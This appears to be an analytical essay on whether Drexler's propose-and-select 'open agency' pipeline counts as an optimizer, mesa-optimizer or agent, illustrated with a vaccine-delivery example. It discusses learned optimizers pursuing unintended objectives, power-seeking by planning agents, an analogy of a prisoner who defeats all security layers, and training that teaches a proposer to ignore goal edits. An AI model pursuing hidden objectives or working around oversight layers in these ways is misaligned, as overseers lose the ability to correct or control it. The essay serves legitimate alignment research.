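# Is a pipeline that proposes plans and selects among them an optimizer, and is it an agent?

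## The pipeline and the three questions asked about it

In a propose-and-select pipeline, one part generates candidate plans, another judges them and picks one, and others carry it out. The parts are AI systems, often working with people. Several proposals for safer AI divide the work this way in the hope of getting very capable planning without building a single machine that decides what to do and then does it. Researchers disagree about how to classify the pipeline as a whole. Some call it an optimizer. Others agree that it optimizes but deny that it is an agent, and still others think it is an agent even though the roles are divided.

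The argument uses several terms from machine learning. An objective function is a rule that gives every option a number by which to rank it, such as the travel time of a route. Search is any procedure that looks through a space of options for ones that score well, as a route planner does with roads. Training is a search over a model's internal settings, called weights. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the model's outputs do well on an objective that the programmers specified. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that training gives every model a purpose in this sense, but that this does not settle whether the finished model pursues a goal of its own. A generative model is a trained model that produces new text, images or plans in response to a prompt. The same prompt yields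 a different output when the random seed changes.

### Drexler's open agency

The pipeline comes from *The Open Agency Model* (2023), a post by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler. He wrote it to oppose the "unitary agent" picture, which he thought had dominated discussion of AI risk. In that picture, a single system has internal goals, forms plans that outsiders may be unable to read, and carries them out itself, while people try to control it from outside.

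An open agency spreads those functions out. People give their goals as prompts to a varied set of generative models, the proposers. A prompt can also include budget limits, a rough plan or a precedent to follow. The proposers write many different plans, and the pipeline discards most of them. Drexler mentions this waste more than once, because discarding most outputs is routine for generative models but would be odd for an agent's own intentions. A varied set of critics then compares the plans and helps to select one. The evaluator is whoever or whatever makes the deciding judgement, which can include the critics. Task-oriented systems, the executors, carry out the chosen plan in small increments, with schedules, budgets and someone to answer to. Independent monitors track progress, and their findings guide revisions to the plan.

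The "open" in the name refers to the plans, which each part passes to the next as descriptions that the next part must be able to read. The process that produces a plan need not be entirely open. In a later comment, Drexler accepted that models working out a proposal together might exchange messages no human could interpret, as long as the resulting plan calls for concrete actions.

Drexler had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and was content to leave board games and driving to unitary agents. But he also thought the pattern was already familiar from small tasks. For example, an assistant that suggests three itineraries and books the one you pick is a modest open agency.

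He wrote that the architecture "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles". A large model of any capability could fill any or all of the roles. His follow-up, *Role Architectures*, adds that similar roles may differ only in their prompts. So a box marked "proposer" in a diagram does not necessarily represent a weak or simple system, and two boxes may represent copies of the same model.

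### One vaccine delivery, five versions

Suppose a regional health authority wants 10,000 vaccine doses delivered in six weeks, within a fixed budget. An official gives a generative model the goal, the budget, a map of clinics and the report on last year's campaign. The model writes 16 plans. One relies on pharmacies, one on schools, and several on mobile clinics with different routes. Three critics read every plan. The first estimates how many people it would reach, the second what it would cost, and the third its risk, which we take to be the number of doses likely to spoil or arrive late. The pipeline then selects one plan, and other systems book vans, order cold boxes and send out appointments, each limited to a narrow task.

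The critics' estimates are conditional: they concern what a plan would achieve if the authority adopted it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave the reason for building advisory systems this way. If developers tune a system to produce results, its advice has to win acceptance before it can produce any, so the tuning favours advice that manipulates the client. The expected result *given* adoption does not depend on the probability of adoption, and a system tuned to that quantity gains nothing by being persuasive. (He added that competition might still favour seductive advisers over useful ones.)

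The same delivery can run through five versions of the pipeline. Each changes one thing about the version before it.

In the advisory version, the pipeline runs once and the official chooses a plan. Drexler was firmest about this part of his scheme; in *Role Architectures*, choice is a human function, which AI systems support with evaluation and explanation. The official sees three estimates for each plan but no total. She can discard any plan that does worse than another on one measure and no better on the rest, which leaves the Pareto-optimal set. That set can include both a plan that reaches 9,500 people for nearly the whole budget and one that reaches 8,000 for half of it, so she has to decide how much reaching the extra 1,500 people is worth. Drexler preferred such menus because human preferences may not reduce to any known or consistent formula. The official is part of the pipeline's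 evaluator here, because her judgement decides which plan is chosen. If we define the pipeline to exclude her, it only produces an annotated menu.

The single-round version replaces her with a program. A program needs a rule for comparing plans, so the three estimates have to become one number. A simple rule would be

score = people reached − *a* × cost − *b* × risk

where *a* and *b* are weights that somebody at the authority fixed in advance. The program computes the score for all 16 plans and keeps the highest. The trade-off that the official would have made while looking at two particular plans now sits in two constants, which somebody settled before any plan existed.

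In the iterated version, the proposer receives its 16 plans with their scores and the critics' comments, writes 16 more, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. The executors act only after the last round, when they receive the best plan found. Drexler's 2019 report described the core of engineering design as a similar cycle of formulating, simulating and scoring candidates against objectives and constraints. The follow-up post notes that ordinary wrapper software can alternate between a proposer and a critic. The proposer's weights stay fixed throughout, so any improvement in its later plans comes from the material added to its prompt.

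The closed-loop version revises the plan in response to results. In week two the monitors report that mobile clinics in two districts have given a third of the doses expected. That report goes into the prompt, the proposer writes new plans for the remaining doses and the remaining four weeks, the evaluator picks one, and the executors switch to it. This corresponds to the monitoring in Drexler's original description. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, assessment also feeds back into plans, and there the feedback can revise the ends as well as the means. In the vaccine example it revises only the means, since the target of 10,000 doses stays fixed.

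Finally, in the jointly trained version, a training step after each selection adjusts the proposer's weights, making plans like the winners more likely and plans like the losers less likely. One delivery would provide very little to learn from, so we assume the authority runs the pipeline over hundreds of campaigns. This training step could be added to any of the other versions, but here we add it to the closed loop. The jointly trained version is the furthest from what Drexler recommends. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explicitly separates learning from use, and treats a frozen model, which performs without modifying itself, as a pattern that developers can keep wherever it is useful. Drexler does expect developers to upgrade components based on experience, but in the jointly trained version the evaluator's choices directly change the proposer's weights.

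Drexler's design doesn't quite match any of the five versions. It combines the human choice of the advisory version with the feedback of the closed-loop version. In the example, every version after the first uses an automated evaluator, so a finding about the closed-loop version applies to Drexler's design only to the extent that it would still hold if the official made the choice instead.

### Optimizer, mesa-optimizer, agent

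People ask three things about a pipeline like this, and they often run them together.

Under the definition Hubinger and colleagues use, the whole pipeline is an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Determining whether it does requires examining the procedure it runs. The quality of its plans and the intentions of its builders are irrelevant.

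Whether the pipeline is a mesa-optimizer depends on where the optimizer came from. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that a training process found rather than one a programmer wrote. The learning algorithm is the base optimizer, and the searching model it produces is the mesa-optimizer. *Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, "below" rather than "above". Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with TreeQN, a game-playing system that looks ahead through a tree of possible futures. Its designers built the tree search in, so it is an optimizer by design. If a plain network with no such module came to run a similar search because searching helped it during training, it would be a mesa-optimizer.

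A system can be partly learned and partly hand-coded, though. The best Go and chess programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss combine a hand-coded tree search with learned heuristics. In the vaccine pipeline, training produced the model that writes the plans, and programmers wrote the software that collects the scores and keeps the highest-scoring plan. We can also ask whether the proposer alone is an optimizer, since a model that writes good delivery plans might search internally before it writes the first word. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for any trained network that implements an optimization process, and they warn against taking it to mean a little agent hidden inside a larger system.

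There is no agreed test for whether the pipeline is an agent, and much of the disagreement is about which test to use. One reference point is Drexler's unitary agent, a single system that contains the goals, plans and actions. Another is "agentic planning", from Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises the term as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. That wording leaves open how many components do the planning and executing. Present-day systems make the question harder to dismiss, because the things people now call AI agents are themselves composites. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a learned core joined through a symbolic interface to engineered software that holds much of the control, and places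 them between bounded services and more integrated agents.

The questions are worth keeping apart because they raise different worries. The worry about learned optimizers is that nobody wrote down the objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may competently pursue the wrong target. An optimizer whose programmers wrote the objective can also go badly wrong, but not in that way. The worry about agents is Carlsmith's: a capable system that plans and acts on an accurate picture of the world, with a problematic objective, would plausibly have reason to seek power over people, because power helps with most objectives. That argument requires planning,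 execution and what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, but it applies whether or not the objective came from training.

So answering yes to one question doesn't settle the others. A hand-written planner connected to real bank accounts could raise Carlsmith's worry without being a mesa-optimizer, while a network that had learned to search over chess moves would be a mesa-optimizer but give Carlsmith little reason to worry. Even the claim that an optimizer has a coherent goal is an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues make this assumption and call it reasonable, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives they fear.

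If the danger is an objective that training left inside the proposer, the health authority should test the proposer, ideally on deliveries unlike any in its training data. If the danger is in how the pipeline behaves over six weeks of planning, acting and replanning, testing the proposer alone could miss it.

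## The view that the loop is an optimizer by definition

The single-round version of the vaccine pipeline, in which a program keeps the best-scoring of 16 plans, seems to fit the search definition easily. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches for elements that "score high" on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They count planning algorithms as optimizers because these search through possible plans and pick the ones that do well on some objective.

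The test is whether a system runs a search, regardless of its results. A bottle cap, the paper's example of a non-optimizer, reliably keeps water in the bottle but fails the test because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Two vaccine pipelines could therefore produce the same plan every time and still be classified differently, if one scores 16 candidates and the other looks up the answer in a table of old campaigns.

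Evan Hubinger defended this focus on internals in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Two models can behave identically throughout training, one because it pursues an internal objective and the other because it has good heuristics, and then behave very differently on new inputs. He also argued that once a system selects from a large space by some criterion, that criterion has become "an objective of sorts", so it should be one people like. This second argument applies to a pipeline as well as to a network. But the definition was written with single trained networks mostly in mind, and its clauses are harder to apply to an assembly of models, software and officials.

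### What counts as inside

A neural network has an obvious boundary, but we have to choose one for the pipeline. A boundary around the proposer alone leaves out the scoring program and may contain no search. If we also include the critics and the software that connects them to the proposer, both the search and the objective are inside.

Hubinger and colleagues provide a precedent for the wider boundary. They describe building the best Go and chess programs as "explicitly making an optimizer", counting the hand-coded search and the learned heuristics together. The vaccine pipeline also has hand-written selection code wrapped around trained models, so it's hard to see why it should be treated differently.

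The advisory version is a less clear case. If the boundary of the system excludes the official, the system produces only an annotated, unranked list of plans. Including her completes the selection, but the criterion for it is in her head. The definition has no rule for choosing between these boundaries, though explaining why the authority adopted a particular plan requires including her.

The closed-loop version raises a similar question about time, because the evaluator chooses again in week two. On the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked whether a person who plans their year, decides to play Go and then plans moves has become an optimizer inside an optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because someone who reuses the same machinery is one optimizer aimed at different things at different times. By that reasoning, the second round of planning is the same optimizer working on the remaining doses.

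### Whether sixteen samples make a search

The definition sets no minimum number of candidates and doesn't say where they have to come from, so drawing plans at random and keeping the best counts as a search, though a crude one. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization by how many times a process can halve the space of options, and picking one plan from 16 amounts to four halvings, or four bits. But the plans have to differ in substance. If all 16 send the same vans to the same clinics and differ only in wording, scoring them can't identify a better plan. Drexler's requirement that proposals vary is therefore part of what makes the loop a search.

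One could object that the proposer largely determines the plan before any selection starts. Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about networks in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). He imagined a small network trained in a game with chests and keys. It moves along the wall until a key comes into view and then heads for the key. The network selects only at the end, when it takes the maximum over its output layer, and Barnett thought that was too little to make it an optimizer. The single-round pipeline similarly does a great deal of learned generation and then takes one maximum.

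But in the same discussion, Barnett agreed that a person who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet, writes a cost beside each and picks the one with the lowest cost "would certainly count". The single-round version does nearly the same thing. It compares complete plans by estimating the results of each before anyone acts on any of them, which the researcher Abram Demski would call selection rather than control. The iterated version is a clearer case, because the scores from one round shape the candidates in the next.

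### Where the objective is written down

The requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. A scoring program meets it most easily, because anyone can read the formula and the constants *a* and *b*.

Even code can mislead readers about what a program optimizes. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable called `my_utility` holds the length of the path and another called `my_maximizer` holds a function that minimizes. The program finds short paths, although its variable names suggest that it looks for long ones. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the negative of the one those names imply. Likewise, if a programmer types a plus sign where the health authority's formula should subtract *b* × risk, the pipeline searches for plans that spoil doses, regardless of the comment above that line.

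A designer could replace the formula with a rubric in a critic's prompt: "prefer plans that reach many people at reasonable cost and with little spoilage". The model that applies the rubric then assigns each plan a number, and a different model might rank the same 16 plans in another order. The objective function is therefore the rubric together with the model, and only the rubric is easy to read.

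A learned judge scores plans using its weights rather than a written rubric. Barnett takes "explicit" to mean that one could easily extract the information, so the judge would not count as an explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues allow a looser reading, since they use "internally-represented" in their glossary and discuss systems in which a trained model supplies the objective while hard-coded software does the searching. The looser reading seems better to me for this kind of pipeline, because under the strict one a loop would stop being an optimizer if its developers replaced the scoring formula with a network that computed exactly the same numbers.

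That leaves the official's unstated taste. If she fills in a spreadsheet, her objective is explicit by anyone's standard. If she picks the plan that feels right, there may be no stable function from plans to values. Evaluators can also apply criteria that nobody listed. Drexler says in a footnote that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This is sensible advice, but it makes the choice depend partly on how well the proposer writes, and the authority's formula has no term for that.

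### Three critics who vote in a circle

So far we have assumed that some function exists, even if nobody can read it. A panel of critics can select plans without having one. Suppose three plans are left, with these estimates:

| Plan | People reached | Share of budget used | Doses at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile clinics | 9,500 | 90% | 300 |
| Schools | 9,000 | 50% | 800 |
| Pharmacies | 8,000 | 60% | 100 |

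The authority drops its formula and has the critics vote on the plans two at a time, each critic looking only at its own measure. Mobile clinics beat schools by two votes to one, on reach and risk. Schools beat pharmacies, on reach and cost. Pharmacies beat mobile clinics, on cost and risk. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no objective function can reproduce it, because such a function *f* would need

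*f*(mobile) > *f*(schools) > *f*(pharmacies) > *f*(mobile),

which puts *f*(mobile) above itself.

The software still has to output a plan. If it compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the plan left out of the first vote always wins, so the order of the files determines the campaign. For example, pharmacies win if the first vote is between mobile clinics and schools, and mobile clinics win if it is between schools and pharmacies.

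One could write a function after the fact that gives 1 to whichever plan came out and 0 to the others. Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar function for bottle caps, which perfectly optimize the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and they find such objectives neither interesting nor useful. The definition excludes these functions because it requires the objective function to be represented inside the system. The voting pipeline generates, compares and selects plans, but it doesn't meet the definition because it has no such function.

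Adding up scores avoids the problem. Measure cost in percentage points of the budget, and set *a* = 20 and *b* = 1. Mobile clinics then score 9,500 − 1,800 − 300 = 7,400, schools 7,200 and pharmacies 6,700. Raise *a* to 40 and schools win with 6,200. Put *a* back to 20 and raise *b* to 5, and pharmacies edge out mobile clinics by 6,300 to 6,200. Any of the three plans can win, depending on constants that somebody chose in advance, but each pair of constants gives a consistent ranking. (Adding up *ranks* is consistent too, but useless here, since all three plans tie.)

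Vetoes define a more limited objective. Suppose the cost critic rejects any plan above 80% of the budget, and the risk critic rejects any plan with more than 500 doses at risk. Only the pharmacy plan passes both. We can write this as a function that gives 1 to acceptable plans and 0 to the rest, and the software does represent the limits explicitly. But if two plans pass, the function doesn't rank them, and a plan over the cost limit fails however many extra vaccinations it would provide.

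Drexler asks for diverse and independent evaluation but does not say how to combine the verdicts. An open agency pipeline could therefore use any of these rules, and whether it meets the definition depends on which one it uses.

### Dalrymple's formal specification

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), a proposal with almost the same name, David Dalrymple (writing as davidad) settles that detail from the start. He also separates planning from acting, but his planner works from a mathematical model of the world and a formal specification of what people want. AI services called elicitors would help people express their wishes in the model's language. To find mistakes in the current specification, some elicitors would look for outcomes that satisfy it but that people would probably hate.

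The planner would then search for policies that do well on the specification under various weightings. A bargaining solver would compute how much each stakeholder gains from each policy and select a compromise where no stakeholder could do better without making another worse off. Finally, the stakeholders would review the compromise, perhaps by weighted majority vote. This vote can't produce a cycle, as the critics' vote did, because it only decides whether one policy is ready to deploy.

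This planner meets every clause of the definition by design. Asked why a formal specification was worth the trouble when people would have to judge it informally anyway and are bad at checking even a few hundred lines, davidad replied that informal judgement is buggy and inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He wanted a property that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, much as laws draw bright lines, rather than one that captures everything people value. By 2024 he thought his Safeguarded AI programme had made the draft largely outdated, although he still considered that programme an open agency architecture.

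An explicit specification doesn't prevent training from producing another optimizer inside one of the policies. He answered that formal checking could rule out behaviour that violates the specification, whatever internal process might have caused it. Drexler's pipeline doesn't include formal checking.

### Why a hand-built loop is no mesa-optimizer

No training process found the outer loop, so it can't be a mesa-optimizer, however well it searches. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the criterion the learning algorithm uses to choose between models, such as accuracy at predicting text. The mesa-objective is the criterion the resulting model uses in its own internal search, and it exists only if the model does such a search. The behavioural objective is what the system appears to pursue from outside. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement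 learning, a method of inferring objectives from behaviour, would recover.

The authority's score formula is the hand-written objective of a hand-written search, not the proposer's base objective or mesa-objective. In this respect the loop is like the game-playing system TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer "by design". They also mention Universal Planning Networks, whose designers built in gradient descent.

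The proposer inside the loop might still be a mesa-optimizer if it searches internally. The term applies to a whole trained network, so the pipeline would then contain a mesa-optimizer without being one.

The learned judge also fits this terminology poorly. Hubinger and colleagues discuss pairing a trained objective with a hard-coded search, and they say developers could train the "mesa-objective" directly, although no training process found the search. They also warn that training would leave such an objective underdetermined on unfamiliar inputs. The pipeline's objective came from training, so the worry about criteria that nobody wrote down applies whatever we call the pipeline.

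### When the proposer might search on its own

Under joint training, the evaluator's choice still decides the current campaign, but it also shapes the proposer's weights, so the evaluator's criterion becomes a base objective. The outer loop is still hand-built, but the training step could turn the proposer into a mesa-optimizer with a slightly different target. Suppose that in every past campaign each booked appointment meant one vaccinated person. A proposer that searched for plans with the most bookings would have done very well in those campaigns, but would go wrong in a district where people book two appointments and attend only one.

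Ordinary training might already have produced a proposer that searches. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when to expect this. A training process has *P* bits of optimization to spend on *N* kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy. It costs *f*(*x*) bits to build a model that can do *x* bits of searching at run time, and whatever remains goes into tuning, spread over all the tasks. The total for each task is

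(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The last term isn't divided by *N*, because the trained model can direct its whole search at the current task. As an illustration, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With 10 kinds of task, the best value of *x* is 5, and search supplies about half a percent of the total. With 100 kinds, *x* is 50 and search supplies 40%. With 1,000, it is best to devote all the training to the ability to search. The paper acknowledges that the formula rests on "many questionable simplifying assumptions", but it shows why varied tasks would favour learned search.

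A general proposer that plans vaccine campaigns one day and factories the next has to handle very varied tasks and predict what patients, pharmacists and drivers will do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model able to reason about people who optimize might reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. But they also expect hard-coded search to reduce the benefit of learned search, so the outer loop may weaken the pressure on the proposer to learn search. Joint training would probably preserve some of that pressure, since a proposer that writes better plans still succeeds more often.

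On AXRP, Hubinger said he had no idea how many real networks search like this, and guessed that most systems of the time did not. Nobody could inspect the models well enough to check.

### Do people fit the definition?

Humans are often given as the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the base optimizer. Barnett objected that they don't fit, because most human behaviour involves no explicit search, and he doubted that anyone could extract a coherent objective function from a brain. On AXRP, Hubinger conceded that people can't run a search every time they move a muscle and called them a "non-central" example, but he said they do sometimes compare strategies and choose the one that best serves what they want.

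A reply to Barnett uses three prisoners to explain why "sometimes" may be enough. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol never does, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escape for one. Five security layers, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, but Bob, like Alice, will look for a plan that defeats all five at once. The vaccine pipeline is closer to Bob. It may spend an hour choosing a plan and six weeks booking vans, but the plan it chooses in that hour determines which vans it books.

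Barnett also objected that a system can fail dangerously without any search. The network that heads for keys could learn the wrong target and pursue it competently. He preferred the term "malign generalization", for cases where a system behaves so badly in new conditions that outright failure would be better. One of the 2019 paper's authors was sympathetic, and was happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, provided people kept the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it.

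That concession fits the footnote in which Hubinger and colleagues say that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. On AXRP, Hubinger gave OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, as a possible example of a coherent objective without search. He guessed that the programs ran mostly on heuristics, though anyone watching would have said they were trying to win. The voting critics show that search can also occur without a coherent objective, since they have no consistent ranking of mobile clinics, schools and pharmacies. Yet if their estimates are right, at least 8,000 people get vaccinated whichever plan is chosen.

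## The view that effects on the world decide, not internal search

Several researchers have tried to define an optimizer by its effects on its surroundings rather than by internal search. Under the search definition, a system that never compares options isn't an optimizer, however reliably it brings about a result. But if a delivery system kept recovering from broken vans and cancelled clinics until people had their vaccinations, most of us would want to call it an optimizer, even if nobody could find a search inside it.

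### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) responded directly to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. He thought the word "optimizer" covered two different things. A selection process can try any option in its space, gets feedback on each one it tries, and only has to get its final output right. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, so it can't fly 16 courses and keep the best. Each turn changes which turns remain possible, and by the time the full result is known, it is too late to change it.

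This affects how you can measure optimization. With 16 vaccine plans on file, you can compare the winner with a plan drawn at random. But the campaign happens only once, so to judge how well the authority steered it, you have to compare it with imagined campaigns, and two people may imagine different ones.

One of Demski's examples is a thermostat, which senses the temperature and corrects it without searching. Another is a guided missile, which may track its target with a simple model and calculate its course from formulae, though he wasn't sure how real missiles work. If so, it has a model of the world and an objective represented in that model, yet the search definition excludes it. A chess program is a controller during the match, because every move counts, but it chooses each move by comparing many alternatives. Demski called search inside a controller the best way we know to build very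 powerful controllers, but he thought systems start to look like agents before that stage.

The single-round version of the vaccine pipeline is close to his most basic example of selection, a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. He says a filter has limited power to optimize because it gets only one iteration, whereas natural selection gets much further by repeating the process. The iterated version also repeats the process, and it contains a small control problem: every round costs money, so the proposer has to use the scores well to decide what to write next. The closed-loop version is more like the chess program, with the six-week campaign as the match.

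Search can also produce a controller before any control begins, as when engineers train a robot's network in a simulator and then deploy it. A single-round pipeline could do the same by picking a plan that includes the instruction "if a clinic falls a fifth behind schedule, send it the nearest spare van". The pipeline's search ends before the campaign starts, but the plan it selected will respond to events.

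Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control precise, but none satisfied him. For example, perfect feedback can't define selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and said he was probably still somewhat confused about the distinction.

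### Searching a spreadsheet or searching the rocks

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth (2021) thought it was more useful to ask where the options are. Suppose you want the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. You could search in the world by taking the rocks one at a time, comparing each on a balance with the reference and with the best rock so far, and keeping the better one. Or you could search in a model by weighing every rock, typing the masses into a spreadsheet and running the same procedure on the numbers.

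The spreadsheet adds new sources of error. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a mass, and at the end you still have to find the right rock. But you can reuse the spreadsheet for other questions, such as which rocks add up to a given weight.

The vaccine pipeline searches a model when it picks among 16 plans. The 9,500 people credited to the mobile clinics are only a critic's estimate, and further searching would not reveal that the estimate is wrong. The authority could instead search in the world by trying pharmacies in one district and schools in another for a week, then expanding whichever vaccinated more people. This would need no critics, but it would use up doses and one of the six weeks.

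Some readers of Wentworth's post doubted that the distinction was deep, since a spreadsheet is also part of the physical world and most projects alternate between models and trials, as the closed-loop version does. The distinction still matters in practice, because the single-round version can't account for a clinic's closure unless somebody has already put it into the model.

### Bottle caps and livers

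Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives two counterexamples to the obvious definition of optimization by effects, under which a system optimizes for an outcome if the outcome would be much worse without it. The first is a bottle cap, without which the water would escape. Hubinger and colleagues later used this example in their paper. The second is Filan's own liver. He would earn nothing without it, but it would be odd to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

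He concluded that a good definition should involve the internal details of the algorithm, because he wanted to be able to tell whether a program optimizes by reading its code, without running it. In a later review of his own post, he said that as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

The same test can also miss real optimizers, as Filan argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person acts on their own decision, but someone else was ready to make them do the same thing anyway. If a neighbouring authority had been ready to deliver the same doses in case our pipeline failed, removing the pipeline would not have changed the doses delivered, even though the pipeline alone determined them.

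A commenter on Filan's first post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, whose goal is to stay on its bottle. No human could expect to remove it. An ordinary cap also stays on, but in far fewer circumstances. This suggests judging a system by how many obstacles it can overcome, which is roughly what Flint's definition does.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed on the way. The system includes both the thing being changed and whatever is changing it, so for the vaccine campaign it includes the vans, doses, clinics and patients as well as the software.

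Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimizing (*x*² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from the estimate *x*. If the estimate starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and later estimates rise towards 1.41421. If you change the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next estimate is 2.916, and later ones fall towards the same answer. Most software would crash or return nonsense if you changed its data like this while it was running.

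But the basin is smaller than the essay implies. If you overwrite the estimate with −3, the program settles on minus the square root of two, even though Flint says the first guess can be any number.

Similarly, if you remove some walls from a house overnight, the building crew puts them back the next day, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. If you push a satellite, however, it stays in its new orbit. The bottle cap isn't an optimizer either, because its target states, with the water inside, are the same as its starting states, and water that gets out doesn't return.

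Flint's answer about the liver is more radical, because he thinks there is generally no answer to which part of a system does the optimizing. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system that tends towards a high bank balance, but asking which part is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He would "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about the whole system. On this view, it would be a mistake to argue over whether the proposer or the evaluator is the optimizer in the vaccine pipeline.

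He offers three measures for comparing systems:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how clearly the system divides into an engine and the thing it works on. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, and it copes better with a shove to the vase than with a cut wire in the robot. A tree doesn't divide at all.
- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells will do it for the robot, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

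Flint places optimizing systems between two classes that Drexler had distinguished, AI services and the narrower class of goal-directed agents. Some services, such as a network that recognises faces, aren't optimizing systems because they don't push the world towards anything. A tree is an optimizing system but, in Flint's view, not an agent.

### Three disturbances to the vaccine campaign

Flint's definition suggests three trials. In the first, the pipeline has chosen the mobile clinics, which should reach 9,500 people, and someone deletes the plan before the executors read it. In the second, the executors carry out that plan, but in week three a refrigerated truck carrying 1,000 doses breaks down, and the driver gets the doses into a hospital's cold store in time. In the third, someone edits the proposer's prompt before planning starts, so that the goal is to vaccinate people over 65 rather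 than all adults. Nobody has run these trials, but the descriptions of the five versions are enough to work out most of the results.

| Version | Delete the plan | Break the truck | Edit the proposer's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | No campaign, unless the official notices | About 8,500 people reached, unless the official steps in | The official gets a menu of plans for over-65s |
| Single-round | No campaign | About 8,500 people reached | The old formula picks among plans for over-65s |
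| Iterated | No campaign | About 8,500 people reached | Scores push later plans back towards all adults |
| Closed-loop | A late start with a new plan | A new plan for the stored doses | The same push, during the campaign as well |
| Jointly trained | Same as closed-loop | Same as closed-loop | The same push, and training may teach the proposer to ignore the edit |

Without feedback from the campaign, the stored doses stay in the hospital and the total falls by 1,000. Like Flint's satellite, the delivery is shifted off course by the disturbance and nothing brings it back. In the closed-loop version, the monitors report the stored doses, and the next plan can include inviting patients to the hospital or hiring another truck.

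That recovery has limits. If the doses had spoiled, the authority would have to buy more, and the mobile-clinic plan leaves only 10% of the budget for surprises, compared with half under the school plan. Replacing a deleted plan in week two also requires the monitors to start work without it and to know that vaccinations should have been under way by then.

So, broadly, a pipeline without feedback optimizes over plans but not deliveries, and one with feedback optimizes over both. This claim needs two qualifications.

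The single-round version is a rather weak optimizer, even over plans, if we judge it by how well it recovers from disturbances. Suppose the program scores the 16 plans in random order and stores the best one so far, and someone erases the stored plan after eight. There is an even chance that the best plan is among the remaining eight, in which case the output doesn't change. Otherwise the best plan is lost, and the program returns the best of the remaining eight. The iterated version does better because the proposer can write a replacement in the next round, much as the square-root program recovers after you overwrite its estimate. But it can't recover a deleted plan once the last round is over.

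The second qualification is that the executors can correct a delivery without help from the planner. A driver who meets a closed road will find another route. If the chosen plan includes instructions for a truck failure, the executors may save the 1,000 doses without any replanning. A single-round pipeline with a careful risk critic might well choose such a plan, but the instructions would cover only foreseen breakdowns. The closed-loop version also has a chance of handling unforeseen ones.

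Joint training makes the pipeline more robust in a way that a single campaign would not reveal. If someone slightly damages a frozen proposer's weights, it will keep writing worse plans indefinitely. Under joint training, later selections push the weights back towards producing plans that the evaluator scores highly, though this may take many campaigns.

The advisory version is harder to classify because it depends on what the official does after choosing a plan. If she does nothing more, the campaign is as exposed as in the single-round version. If she reads the daily figures and phones the hospital, she closes the loop herself. Flint's building crew also consists of people, so human involvement doesn't stop a system from being an optimizing system. Drexler's design, in which people choose and monitors report back, passes the truck test for the same reason as the closed-loop version. It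 might do better, since an experienced official can handle problems that no one thought to put in a prompt.

### What an edited prompt shows

The third disturbance tests retargetability, and the result depends on which text is edited. Changing the proposer's goal changes the candidates but not the scoring formula. In the single-round version, the authority gets the plan for over-65s that scores best under a formula meant for all adults. In the iterated version, the first 16 plans score low because the formula rewards reaching all adults and they reach far fewer people. The proposer receives those scores before it writes again. It may keep writing plans for over-65s or return to plans for all adults, depending on whether the prompt or the scores influence it more.

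If the prompt stays the same but "people reached" in the formula is changed to "people over 65 reached", every automated version will favour plans for over-65s, although the single-round version can only choose from what the proposer wrote. The change will take full effect more slowly under joint training, because the proposer's weights still reflect hundreds of selections under the old formula. If the authority gave the proposer and the evaluator the same goal statement, a single edit would redirect the whole pipeline at once.

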